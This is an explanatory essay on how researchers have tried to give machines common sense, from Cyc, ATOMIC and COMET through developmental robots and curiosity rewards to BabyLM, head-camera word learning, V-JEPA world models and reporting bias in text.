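ATOMIC, which Maarten Sap and colleagues released in 2019, is about events and people. Crowdworkers completed if-then statements about some 24,000 everyday events, such as "if X pays Y a compliment, then Y will probably return it." ATOMIC has about 877,000 statements of nine kinds, including why X did something and how Y feels afterwards. In a later study, people judged samples of ATOMIC and ConceptNet and accepted nearly nine in ten statements from each.

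Even 877,000 statements cover very few of the things that can happen to someone in a day. Antoine Bosselut and colleagues therefore used the collections as training data. They fine-tuned a language model, COMET, also in 2019, to complete such statements, including ones about events that aren't in the collections. People accepted up to 77.5% of its best guesses for ATOMIC and 91.7% for ConceptNet. COMET covers far more than a stored list, but it lacks much of what Lenat wanted from logic. It can't show the axioms behind an answer, and people rejected more than a fifth of its best guesses for ATOMIC.

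### Why Cyc stalled

Liu's explanation focuses on the reading stage. Lenat held that a program needs a lot of common sense before it can understand ordinary text. In "the ink is in the pen" and "the sheep is in the pen", you need to know about sizes and animals to tell which kind of pen is meant. He also held that neural networks couldn't acquire common sense by training from scratch. Yet in his last paper, published in 2023 with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, he judged that the chatbots ChatGPT and Bard were often better than Cyc at understanding language, and hoped that such models could translate English into Cyc's logic. Liu argues that if they can, either they have picked up common sense without a hand-built foundation, or understanding text doesn't require it. In both cases, Lenat was wrong that the decades of hand entry had to come first.

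Lenat could have replied that a translator that is often right still needs something reliable to check it. That is a reasonable case for Cyc, but it differs from his case in 1985, which was that hand-built knowledge would make reading possible.

Liu also suspects that much of what people write can't be expressed in Cyc's logic. This is harder to judge, because Cycorp, the company Lenat founded to continue the project, published so little. Liu found only four published examples of Cyc translating English into logic, all simple. In 2015, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who both favour giving machines explicit knowledge, complained that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of Cyc. Some anonymous former employees say that programmers often wrote special procedures by hand to get answers that Lenat believed Cyc had worked out from general knowledge. Liu treats these accounts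 as unverified, but if true, they would explain why Cyc could satisfy customers without becoming generally intelligent.

Cyc's defenders can point to those customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes Cyc's use at the Cleveland Clinic, where doctors could ask for "patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" (a heart operation) and were meant to get a list of patients with the reasoning behind each choice. Lenat said the clinic's system needed about 120,000 new assertions, or 0.5% of the knowledge base, and that 95% of the assertions it used to answer questions were already in Cyc. These figures are the best evidence that the general knowledge was worth having, but they come from Lenat himself and don't show how well a specialised program without that knowledge would have done.

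Lenat also cited funding in Cyc's defence. He said in 2005 that because Cycorp depended on contracts, perhaps half of its funding pushed the project in the direction it needed to go. In Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life*, Ramanathan Guha, who worked on Cyc in its early years, credits it with techniques for reasoning at scale and for representing context that now affect most people's lives. Guha may well be right, but these techniques fall far short of what Lenat set out to build.

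Cyc's failure also doesn't refute the idea that a machine needs a lot of knowledge about the world. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) agrees with Lenat "wholeheartedly" about that, and treats how to encode the knowledge and how to use it as separate questions.

### Written knowledge and language models

Lenat and Marcus proposed combining the two approaches. A language model could suggest new assertions for Cyc, and Cyc could check the model's answers and show its reasoning step by step. They argued for this with examples but did not experimentally compare a model with and without Cyc. In 2025, Vinay Chaudhri and colleagues reported on a workshop where more than 50 researchers discussed what a successor to Cyc should look like. They favoured an open framework, which would at least avoid Cyc's secrecy. Many groups could contribute modules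 of knowledge to it, and people would test it in practical applications.

Stankovic's design adds written constraints and default reasoning to a language model. In one of his examples, an assistant for ambulance crews, the developers would write down rules such as never giving a certain drug to a diabetic. The assistant would offer several suggestions so that the crew could reject a silly one, such as telling the patient to stand up. If the patient's heart then stopped, default reasoning would let the assistant withdraw its earlier advice. A fairly short list of rules could be valuable here because the designers know which mistakes would be worst, but a general assistant has no such list.

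Stankovic also points out that people often disagree about what is common sense. In a study he describes, agreement was around 80% for simpler statements, such as facts about technology, but close to 50% for those involving behaviour and social norms. Microtheories could store the different opinions separately, but the program would still have to find out which opinion applies to the person it is talking to.

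In 2021, Jena Hwang and colleagues trained a small language model on an enlarged version of ATOMIC, one of the cheaper collections of everyday knowledge. People accepted its statements about 12 percentage points more often than those of GPT-3, a general model from 2020 with more than 400 times as many adjustable weights. Written knowledge therefore helped on this task, although GPT-3 saw only a few examples of the task and is much weaker than the models of 2026.

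A year later, Peter West and colleagues had GPT-3, rather than people, write the everyday statements. They then used a second model, trained on people's judgements of such statements, to remove the bad ones. The resulting collection was larger than the one people had written, and human judges found it more accurate.

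## What happened when researchers tried to raise machines like children?

A machine that relies on written knowledge has only what people thought to write down. The developmental approach instead gives it a real or simulated body and lets it learn from experience. In *Autonomous Mental Development by Robots and Animals*, Weng, McClelland and colleagues (2001) wrote that this would require a robot to start running a developmental program at "birth". The robot would then gain its abilities by interacting with the real world through its own sensors and limbs, while people "raised" it.

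Engineers at the time normally started with a task, decided how the machine should represent it, and wrote a program around that representation. To find faces in pictures, for example, an engineer might have the program look for skin colour. Machine learning, as Weng and his coauthors described it, only adjusted numbers within a representation that somebody had already designed. A developmental program has to form its own representations, because its programmer doesn't know what the robot's owners will want to teach it. It also has to learn while it acts and build complex skills on simpler ones. Weng and his coauthors gave the example of a robot that can't learn to write because it can't hold a pen.

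The researchers expected this approach to be easier than programming one task after another. They thought the principles by which a brain picks up patterns must be much simpler than the rules that determine what a camera records, since the light reaching a single pixel depends on the lamps, the shapes and surfaces of objects, the angle and the camera itself. As evidence, they cited experiments in which scientists connected a young ferret's optic nerves to the pathway for hearing. The hearing part of its brain came to represent sights, and the animal learned to do visual tasks with it. This suggests that the same learning principles can serve both senses, but it doesn't show what those principles are, and a simple principle can be very hard to find.

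After somebody pushed Weng's own robot, SAIL, along the corridors of a large building, it could find its way through similar corridors with its two video cameras. After people showed it toys and guided its hand to them, it could recognise the toys and reach for them by itself. The rest of the time, a "robot-sitter" let it explore and pressed a "good" or a "bad" button, close to the reward and punishment Turing had in mind for his child machine. Another early robot, Darwin V, learned to recognise an object wherever it appeared in view. Weng and colleagues give no success rates for either robot. Weng also reports experiments on four skills that infants learn early: navigating by sight, finding objects, turning the eyes to an object, and the first attempts at reaching.

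Other projects had similar results. Cog, a humanoid torso that Rodney Brooks's group at MIT began building in 1993, learned by trial and error to reach towards things it saw. Luc Steels had robots play language games, in which one robot names an object and another guesses which object the word refers to. The robots adjust their vocabularies when the guess is wrong, and after many games the group shares a set of words that nobody programmed. These were real achievements, but each was a particular skill learned in a setting that people had arranged.

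### Curiosity as a reward

Nobody can spend years rewarding a robot by pressing buttons, so a developmental robot must compute its own reward. One candidate is surprise, measured by how wrong the robot's predictions are. But a robot with this reward would stay in front of a randomly flickering screen forever, because it could never learn to predict the flicker.

Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues, in *The Playground Experiment*, rewarded the robot for learning progress instead. Their mechanism, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, works roughly like this:

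1. Before each action, the robot predicts what its sensors will register afterwards.
2. It acts, and records how far the prediction was from the result.
3. It groups this error with earlier errors from similar situations, and splits a group in two once it contains enough examples.
4. For each group, it calculates how much the average error has recently fallen.
5. It usually chooses the action that promises the largest fall, and sometimes a random one, so that it also finds new activities.

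The reward in step 4 is

r(t) = Ē(t − τ) − Ē(t)

where Ē(t) is the average error over the latest tries in a group, and Ē(t − τ) is the same average τ tries earlier. With some invented errors, the two kinds of reward compare as follows:

| Activity | Earlier error | Recent error | Reward for surprise | Reward for progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at a blank wall | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
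| Watching a random flicker | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Batting at a hanging toy | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The robot chooses the flicker over the toy if it is rewarded for surprise, but not if it is rewarded for improving its predictions. Once it can predict the toy as well as it ever will, that reward also falls to zero and the robot turns to something else.

Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, put a real robot on a baby's play mat with objects it could learn to manipulate. They report that the robot began with what was easy to learn and moved on to harder activities, although nobody had programmed the order. The result is striking because most plans for educating a machine need somebody to write the curriculum, but the play mat offered only a handful of things to learn.

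Oudeyer and Kaplan (2006), in *Discovering communication*, went further and suggested that children might discover communication in the same way, by playing. Their robot was surrounded by objects, only some of which communicated, and it came to favour vocal exchanges without any specific reward for communicating. *Wanting to be Understood* (2025), a more recent simulation, gives some reason for caution. Its agents, which had a somewhat different curiosity reward, briefly showed a strong preference for interacting with each other, but with curiosity as their only drive they showed no lasting preference.

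Curiosity also can't make up for a learner that generalises badly. A robot with ten joints, each of which can take five positions, has about 9.8 million possible poses. At one pose a second, it would need almost four months to try them all. To learn faster, it has to infer something about the poses it hasn't tried from the ones it has.

### A preschool for AGI

In *AGI Preschool*, Bugaj and Goertzel (2009) proposed teaching and testing early AGI systems in environments loosely modelled on preschools. The preschool could be a real room with a robot or a virtual world with a simulated body. It would have a table of blocks, a circle of chairs for conversation, objects to handle, a space for playing with balls, and a corner for role play.

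The preschool became part of a larger roadmap, which a dozen researchers worked on before, during and after a workshop in Tennessee in October 2009. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, took its stages from Piaget:

- From birth to two years, children learn to perceive and move, to search for hidden objects and to use simple tools.
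- From two to six, they acquire language, drawing and mental images, but can't yet coordinate these logically.
- From six to adolescence, they learn to reason about classes and numbers.
- From adolescence on, they can reason deductively and about hypothetical events.

Across these stages, the roadmap placed settings in which to test a machine. Besides the preschool, they included learning unfamiliar video games, working through the reading curriculum of a grade school, and attending a high-school class as a character on a big screen. The hardest was a test suggested by a remark of Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, in which a robot has to walk into a stranger's house and make a cup of coffee. Here are some of the sample tests:

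| Setting | Test |
|---|---|
| Virtual preschool | Learn to build a pyramid of blocks faster when the teacher adds spoken instructions to examples and rewards |
| Virtual preschool | Sam leaves the room and Ben moves Sam's ball to another box. Say where Sam thinks the ball is |
| Robot preschool | After a teacher has bent the robot into a pose, stand normally and then repeat the pose |
| Coffee test | Respond properly on finding that it has knocked on the wrong door |

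The roadmap gives no dates, but it suggests a way to measure progress. A system that did well on tests covering half of the listed abilities, in several settings, would have made very substantial progress, and one that covered 90% would be "almost there". Adams and his coauthors called this a rough, qualitative assessment. They also saw that a team could cheat by combining many specialised programs, one for each test, and hoped that broad tasks in unfamiliar surroundings would discourage this.

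Researchers built much less than they planned. Goertzel's group used its OpenCog software to control animated characters that built things with blocks in a video-game world, and used it in a simpler way to control a small humanoid robot. The group also planned to have a more expressive robot play with blocks and talk about its play. A few years after the preschool proposal, Goertzel and Yu wrote in *From here to AGI* that the complex architectures meant for AGI were still partially implemented and inadequately tested.

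### Children and agents in the same game

Developmental researchers often say that children explore better than machines, but for a long time nobody had put the two in the same environment. Kosoy, Collins and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Exploration*, let children steer through a virtual maze that AI researchers use to train agents. The children first explored freely, and then had to find a piece of candy in a maze with the same layout. In preliminary results, those who had explored more found it faster:

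| Children | Share of maze explored | Average steps to the candy |
|---|---|---|
| Low explorers | about 22% | 95 |
| Medium explorers | about 44% | 89 |
| High explorers | up to 71% | 66 |

Exploring probably helped the children, but those who were more skilled with the controller may have been better at both exploring and the task. Kosoy and her coauthors compared the children's routes with those of a simple search procedure and did not report scores for trained agents.

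*Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared adults and children with trained agents in Crafter, a game like Minecraft in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and tries to stay alive. The people played for up to 20 minutes, with no instructions about the goal and no score. The agents, 13 for each kind of reward, learned by reinforcement over a million steps. Even a person who made five moves a second would make only 6,000 in 20 minutes.

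Adults did better than the curiosity-driven agents on all five measures of exploration, including map coverage and the number of game achievements unlocked, and better than the children on four. Lidayan and her coauthors report no significant advantage for children over the agents on these measures, so the study is weaker support for children as model explorers than its title might suggest. Agents with rewards tailored to the game did about as well as adults on one measure, the average share of achievements unlocked per round.

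The researchers then asked which kind of curiosity correlated with good exploration. Entropy measures how varied a player's situations are. Information gain measures how much the player sees that is new. Empowerment measures how much control the player has over what happens next. A player has two bits of empowerment if four actions reliably lead to four different results, and zero if none of the actions does anything. Among both adults and children, players who unlocked more achievements had higher entropy and empowerment, but not higher information gain. A player can gain plenty of information by trying every action everywhere, even if most of them have no effect. The study did not test learning progress, and its correlations can't show what people were aiming for.

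The children also talked to themselves, saying about 16 words a minute compared with the adults' eight, and the children who more often stated goals, such as "I need meat!", explored better. The human players already knew that people need food and that a pickaxe is for breaking stone. Some of the gap between adults and agents may therefore come from this common sense, which would also help to explain why the adults did better than the children.

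### Why it did not produce general intelligence

The robots' slowness is part of the explanation, mainly because their learning algorithms needed so much more experience than a child does. A robot can't practise faster than real time, and people have to look after it. But a child can't learn faster than real time either, and by LeCun's count has been awake for only about 16,000 hours by the age of four. A robot running day and night would match that in less than two years. The agents in Crafter had no physical bodies to slow them down, and they still fell short of adults after far more practice.

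It is harder to rule out that the machines had too little computing power. SAIL and Darwin V came more than a decade before neural networks suddenly improved at recognising objects. They used far less computing power than now goes into a large language model, so their results can't show what a childlike learner would do with that much.

The weak learning algorithms seem to deserve most of the blame. A preschool can only educate a pupil that is able to learn, and the preschool and the roadmap described lessons and tests but left others to build the pupil. The history of the company GoodAI fits this explanation. According to GoodAI's *Roadmap*, its 2017 plan was an ordered list of skills that its AI would have to acquire, while its 2021/22 plan was about how a system could learn to learn, keep learning and generalise.

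The idea of raising machines like children was partly mistaken. Weng and his coauthors were right that a general machine would have to form its own representations and do tasks its programmers hadn't foreseen. Language models do both to a large extent, without a body or childlike development. They can write essays without having held a pen, so machines can acquire some abilities that children develop late without first acquiring the earlier ones. It is less clear whether they can acquire everyday physical knowledge this way.

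Defenders of the approach can reply that it was never meant only to build an adult mind. In *On the Impact of Robotics in Behavioral and Cognitive Sciences* (2010), Oudeyer argues that robots have changed how scientists think about behaviour and cognition in animals and people. This is a good defence of the research, but not of the 2001 claim that development would be the easier way to an intelligent machine. Oudeyer's *Autonomous development and learning in artificial intelligence and robotics* (2017) responds to that claim by proposing to combine curiosity, social learning and a body with deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. This is sensible to try if weak algorithms were the main problem.

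The research continues, mostly on a small scale. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) studies how agents should divide their effort between learning about the world and gaining control over it, since each makes the other easier. A child who learns to walk, for example, has more to be curious about. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025) reports that children and adults are sensitive to how much control they have when they try to work out cause and effect. Many robot builders now start from pretrained models instead of having robots learn from scratch, like infants.

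The AGI preschool also has a successor in *The Tong Test*, which proposes to judge AGI in settings where it has to deal with objects and people at once. A household robot might find a crying baby on the floor, or a hundred-dollar bill next to spilled coffee, and would have to work out what to do without being told. In 2026, its proponents followed this with a testing framework whose first stage is based on how children develop from birth to age six. Like the AGI preschool, the framework specifies what a machine should be able to do at each stage, but not how the machine should learn to do it.

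## What can a machine learn from the sights and words a child receives?

A machine might not need a body or a teacher if what a child sees and hears contains enough to learn from. Researchers can test this by training a neural network only on recordings of a child's surroundings, or on about as many words as a child hears. If the network learns something, the data were enough to learn it from. Failures are harder to interpret. The network may lack something the child has, such as the chance to handle things, answers to its questions or perhaps some inborn knowledge, or it may just be a poor learner.

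### A child's ration of words

Children can acquire language from fewer than 100 million words, while large language models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many, as Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*. BabyLM is a yearly competition, begun in 2023, that limits training text to an amount realistic for a child, with 100 million words in one track and 10 million in another. The standard 100-million-word collection includes 29 million words of speech to children, but the rest is mostly children's stories, film subtitles and simple encyclopedia articles, which means much of the content is unrealistic for a child.

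The winners of the first round beat Llama 2, a model trained on about two trillion tokens, on the challenge's own tests. Progress since then has been uneven. For the 2025 round, which Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, the organisers ruled that a model could go through its text at most about ten times. They also retrained the 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, and an older design as baselines:

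| Word limit | Measure | Best new model | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | Language tasks | 58.4 | 63.0 |
| 100 million | Similarity to people | 23.6 | 26.5 |
| 10 million | Language tasks | 58.3 | 57.3 |
| 10 million | Similarity to people | 31.5 | 19.8 |

The average scores don't show how much better the small models did on grammar than on everyday knowledge. One grammar test uses pairs of sentences such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks", and a model is right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. Some of the small models did about as well on this test as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters (adjustable weights). They did worse than both Llama and people on a set of tasks that require understanding a passage. They scored below 60% on Elements of World Knowledge, a test of everyday knowledge on which guessing gives 50%.

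This is probably because every sentence is an example of grammar, but very few mention what happens to a glass of water when somebody tips the tray.

The small models are also hard to teach through instructions or examples in their input. The organisers had hoped to test them this way, but found that models trained on so little text couldn't reliably do in-context learning, which means using information in the current input without changing the model's weights. Earlier research had found that the mechanism behind this ability develops only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, whereas a child can follow an example long before hearing that many words.

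A new track let small models get feedback from a larger one, but this didn't make up the difference either. The winning model wrote endings to stories, and a Llama model scored them for coherence, readability and creativity. The winner reached 54.4 on the language tasks, well below the 63.0 that GPT-BERT reached by training on text alone. Charpentier and colleagues conclude that such feedback doesn't yet work as well as plain training on text. The 2026 round, described in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), adds a track for languages other than English, and its workshop is scheduled for late October.

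### Does it help to start with the easy words?

Parents speak simply to babies, and schools teach addition before algebra. Curriculum learning likewise orders a network's training data, usually from easy to hard. It was the most popular approach in the 2025 round of the BabyLM challenge, but the best results came from changes to the network's design or to what it had to predict. According to *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (2025), orders fixed in advance have brought no consistent benefit in the challenge.

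An experiment with far more text suggests that the benefit may be real but temporary. In *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025), researchers trained models with half a billion parameters on 10 billion tokens of text, sorted by one of six measures of difficulty. With five of the six, sorted text gave better results than shuffled text for roughly the first 4 billion tokens. The lead then shrank, and by the end the models trained on sorted text were level with the one trained on shuffled text or only slightly ahead.

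Adjusting the difficulty during training looks more promising. The winner on language tasks in the 10-million-word track learned by filling in hidden words, and its training procedure repeatedly selected the words it was currently worst at predicting. A good tutor also chooses the next exercise based on how the pupil did on the last one. As a compromise, *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* proposes fixing the order of the training examples in advance, but basing it on a score that reflects how a model learns during training.

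### One child's view

Text of any kind leaves out what the words refer to. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University reported in *Science* that a network had learned the meanings of some words from recordings made by one child's head camera. *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning* (2025) describes the training data as 600,285 video frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances addressed to the child. They came from around 200 hours of footage, recorded when the child was 6 to 25 months old. By LeCun's count, 200 hours is little more than 1% of a child's waking hours by the age of four.

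The model, CVCL, has two parts. One turns a frame into a vector (a list of numbers), and the other does the same for an utterance. Training makes the two vectors more similar if the frame and the utterance come from the same moment, and less similar if they don't. In its usual form, this contrastive objective minimises

loss = −log [ e^(s(f,u)/τ) / Σ e^(s(f,u′)/τ) ]

where s(f,u) is the similarity between a frame f and its own utterance u, the sum runs over all the utterances in the current batch, and τ is a scaling number. With four utterances that are all equally similar to the frame, the fraction is 1/4 and the loss is about 1.39. If the right utterance comes to stand out so much that the fraction rises to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.11. Nobody labels a ball as a ball. But if "ball" keeps turning up when there is a ball in view, moving the word's vector closer to those frames reduces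 the loss.

The researchers tested the model by giving it a word and four frames, only one of which showed the kind of thing the word names. The model chose correctly about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Its score was close to that of CLIP, a model that OpenAI had trained on 400 million captioned images.

This is strong evidence that a child could learn some nouns just from what it sees while people talk. But the test frames came from the same child's recordings, so the model may have been trained on images of the same ball. The labelled collection has only 26 classes, according to *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* (2025). The model also received written transcripts already divided into words, whereas a baby has to divide the speech it hears into words itself. And identifying which frame shows a ball takes much less understanding than knowing that a ball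 will roll off a sloping table.

Later studies have extended the result. In *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, Vong and Lake (2025) used automatic transcription to get seven times as much data from three children, and found that networks could learn word meanings from each child's recordings. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) describes a larger model that uses 138 hours of the three children's video. Its developers kept only the clips in which, according to an existing model, the speech matched the picture well enough. A child gets no such help, and this filtering makes the new model depend partly on data that no child saw.

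Another way to help is to build in a preference for objects. The system in *Objects Before Words* (2026) picks out candidate objects in each frame, follows them for a short time around each utterance, and matches the utterance to the whole collection. This works better for speech about things that have just left the picture or are about to appear. Some psychologists regard the ability to pick out objects as innate, but building it in improved accuracy on the labelled frames by only 2.6 percentage points over CVCL.

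### Predicting what happens next

A network can also learn from video without any words, by predicting the missing parts. Predicting every pixel would force it to guess at the unpredictable details that LeCun thinks a good learner has to discard. V-JEPA, a model developed at Meta while LeCun worked there, predicts an abstract description instead:

1. The training program hides part of a video, such as one region of the picture over several frames.
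2. An encoder network turns what is left into a representation, which is a large set of numbers.
3. A predictor network uses this to predict the representation of the hidden part.
4. The program compares the prediction with the representation of the real video and adjusts the networks to reduce the difference.

The encoder can drop whatever is unpredictable, since a detail missing from the representation can't cause a prediction error. In the extreme case, which researchers call collapse, the encoder gives every video the same representation, so the predictions are always correct but useless. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) prevents collapse by adding a second term to the training objective that makes the representations spread out in a bell-shaped distribution. The model has only 15 million parameters and can learn from raw pixels on a single graphics processor within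 hours.

The same prediction error makes it possible to copy the psychologists' looking-time experiments. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, gave V-JEPA some frames of a video, had it predict the representation of the next ones, and measured

surprise(t) = ‖ predicted representation(t) − actual representation(t) ‖

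Researchers measured V-JEPA's surprise at pairs of videos that were the same except for one impossible event, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out. V-JEPA counted as correct when its surprise was higher for the impossible video. Nobody had trained it to tell possible from impossible videos.

V-JEPA was right on 98% of the pairs in IntPhys, a set of simple computer-generated scenes, and on 66% and 62% in two other collections, GRASP and InfLevel. Guessing would be right on 50%. Two multimodal language models (which take images or video as well as text) and a model that predicts pixels did little better than untrained networks.

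A smaller version of V-JEPA did well on tests of object permanence and of whether objects need support, but the researchers found no reliable gain on collisions or on whether one solid object can pass through another. Training on 128 hours of video was enough to beat chance, and about 1,300 hours, a twelfth of the time a child has been awake by age four, gave high scores on IntPhys.

### A harder test

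Success on IntPhys was a poor predictor of success on more realistic scenes. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) presents 1,416 videos with detailed lighting, cluttered backgrounds and, in many of them, a moving camera. The videos come in sets of four. In one set, a ball rolls down a path that either has a brick on it or doesn't, and the ball either changes course or rolls straight on. Rolling straight on is possible without the brick and impossible with it. A model therefore can't succeed by always judging one kind of movement impossible, which makes this a better control than the drawbridge experiment had.

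| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| People | not given | 96.4% | 92.4% |

V-JEPA 2, the newer model, was slightly better than its predecessor on the hard test and clearly worse on the easy one. Even its 57.5% on the main set is flattering, because Bordes and colleagues ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best result. They ran the held-out set, which has 172 pairs of videos, only once. A model that guessed on every pair would score between about 43% and 57% nineteen times out of twenty, so V-JEPA 2's 56.4% on that set could be luck.

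The only training the people needed was ten ordinary videos to get used to the style. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't show how today's strongest systems would score. But a model can evidently learn to expect hidden objects to persist in simple scenes and still be unable to apply this when the scene is busy and the camera turns away.

### From prediction to action

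V-JEPA 2 is more convincing as a planner for robots. Meta's researchers trained it on more than a million hours of internet video, then used under 62 hours of robot video to train a predictor that takes a robot's actions into account. Given a picture of the desired result, the program predicts the results of many possible sequences of actions, picks the one that ends closest to the goal's representation, carries out the first step and plans again. Robot arms in two laboratories could pick up objects and put them down this way without any training data from those laboratories. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that planning took about 16 seconds per action, compared with about four minutes when a model had to generate pixels. Picking up a cup in plain view requires much less memory than keeping track of a hidden one, which may explain why the model could handle objects and still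 fail IntPhys 2.

In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) tested whether larger models do better by training models with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on 15,022 hours of video from 12 types of robot. Prediction errors fell so smoothly as computing power increased that the researchers could forecast them for bigger models. Some abilities appeared only in the larger models. For example, models with at least 2 billion parameters kept the gripper closed after grasping an object, while smaller ones often opened it by accident and dropped the object.

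Other recent work addresses different weaknesses. *H-JEPA* (2026) describes a model that plans at several timescales, with the higher levels predicting further ahead in less detail. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) trains the world model together with the part that chooses actions. It reports 89.7% success on tasks that involve a lot of contact with objects, up from 28.6% for earlier models of this type. Success on long tasks rose less, from 10.9% to 46.2%.

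Most of the published evidence for this approach comes from outside LeCun's company, AMI Labs. When the company raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* noted that it had no product or research results. RoboJEPA comes from Meta and research groups in Montreal, and H-JEPA's lead author is a doctoral student LeCun advises at New York University, though French Tech Journal (2026) treats both as tests of AMI's architecture. LeCun also co-wrote *LeWorldModel*, which lists only universities, the Mila institute and a Samsung laboratory as affiliations.

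Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026) reports that LeCun and two colleagues proved when a model of this type will recover the real quantities behind a video, such as an object's position. One condition is that the data cover the possible situations fairly evenly. With a simulated two-jointed arm, the model recovered the true joint angles with an R² of about 0.95, where 1 is perfect, if the training data showed all positions equally often. If the data came from an arm pursuing a goal, R² never rose above 0.5. Another person's recordings may therefore be a poor substitute for exploring, because they show only the situations that person got into.

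### Models and young children

Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) have come closest to giving a machine a child's physical understanding using children's own video. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, they trained a network called BabyZWM on 868 hours of head-camera video from 34 children between about five months and five years old. The network receives one full frame and a random tenth of a frame from a fraction of a second later, and has to fill in the rest of the later frame. The first frame shows what things look like, so the few patches of the second are useful mainly for working out what has moved.

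Once the network is trained, the researchers query it by making a small change to its input. To find an object's edges, they shift one patch of the object and see which other pixels the network moves with it. With similar methods, BabyZWM judged which of two points was further away with over 90% accuracy, better than GPT-4o. It also scored close to 100% on most parts of a test of what happens when a hand pushes, lifts or supports something.

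A version trained on 132 hours of recordings from a single child did about as well on most tasks. Its performance changed little when it was trained on the recordings only once, in order of the child's age, which is roughly how the child experienced the events.

The physics test is easier than it sounds, because the program shows the network where the hand ends up and counts a prediction as correct if it is closer to the real outcome than to the starting picture. The test also leaves out object permanence, since the network has no memory beyond two frames.

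Large multimodal models, by contrast, answer difficult questions about pictures but have trouble with things that children find easy. *BabyVision* (2026) tests them on telling similar shapes apart, following lines, understanding space and recognising simple patterns, which children aged 3 to 12 can do with little or no help from language. The best model in the comparison, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, below six-year-olds and far below the adults' average of 94.1%. Developers have released stronger models since January, so the gap may have changed. Such comparisons can also include very few children. *KidVis* (2026) compares 20 models with just three children aged six or seven, who averaged about 95 out of 100.

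### How much has to be built in?

V-JEPA learned some of these expectations from video, although nobody built any facts about objects into the model. Garrido and colleagues argue that this challenges the theory of core knowledge. But IntPhys 2 suggests that V-JEPA's knowledge is narrower than people's, and a network that learns something from internet videos doesn't show that babies learn it too.

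The results are better evidence about whether a way of learning can be innate. BabyZWM had no innate facts, but its way of learning was carefully chosen. It did substantially worse when Aw and colleagues hid equal parts of both frames, and V-JEPA 2, trained on the same children's video, did not reach BabyZWM's level on the physics test. Aw and colleagues also wrote the procedures for getting answers from the network, and they suggest that evolution might have given children something similar. On this view, a child is born with a learning method and ways of using what it learns, and gets the facts from experience. Anyone building Turing's child machine would then have a lot of design work to do before the first lesson, but would not have to supply a list of facts about objects.

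We don't yet know whether real children start out that way. The recordings can't settle it, because the children in these collections were already five or six months old when they first wore a camera. At three and a half months, some of the babies Baillargeon tested already seemed to expect a hidden box to stay where it was.

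## How much common sense have language models learned from text?

A language model trained only on text never sees anything fall. During pretraining, the model is given a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next word. The training program then adjusts the weights to make the actual next word more likely. (The model actually predicts tokens, many of which are whole words.) The loss for each prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the actual next word.

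Take the sentence "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break", an example from Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*. How well a model predicts the last word depends on what it has already learned. With some invented numbers:

- A model that knows only grammar expects a verb. If it spreads its probability evenly over 5,000 verbs, the loss is about 8.5.
- A model that has also noticed which verbs occur near "glass" might narrow the choice to 50, such as "shine", "melt" and "break". The loss falls to about 3.9.
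- A model that has picked up that dropped glasses usually break, and that "but" introduces something unexpected, might give "break" a probability of one half. The loss is then about 0.7.

The model could also reduce the loss by memorising the sentence, but it can't memorise everything. A model with 70 billion two-byte parameters takes up 140 billion bytes, less than a six-hundredth of the text in LeCun's calculation. What it learns about fragile things also helps it predict what follows "the vase slipped out of her hands and", so learning the general fact takes less room than storing every sentence that depends on it. This is why predicting words can teach a model about glasses, even from a sentence about one that didn't break.

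### What people leave out

People seldom write down what everyone knows, and they write a great deal about what is unusual. Gordon and Van Durme call the resulting mismatch between text and the world reporting bias. They counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006:

| Frequent in text | Count | Rare in text | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| murdered | 2,843,529 | breathed | 725,034 |
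| was late | 368,922 | was on time | 23,997 |
| my (your, his, her) eyes | 18,455,030 | my (your, his, her) spleen | 47,216 |

Plane crashes were mentioned in text more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes, although in the United States in 2006 a motorcycle was about 650 times as likely as a plane to crash per mile traveled. A program that used counts like these to estimate how often things happen would rank murder as more common than breathing.

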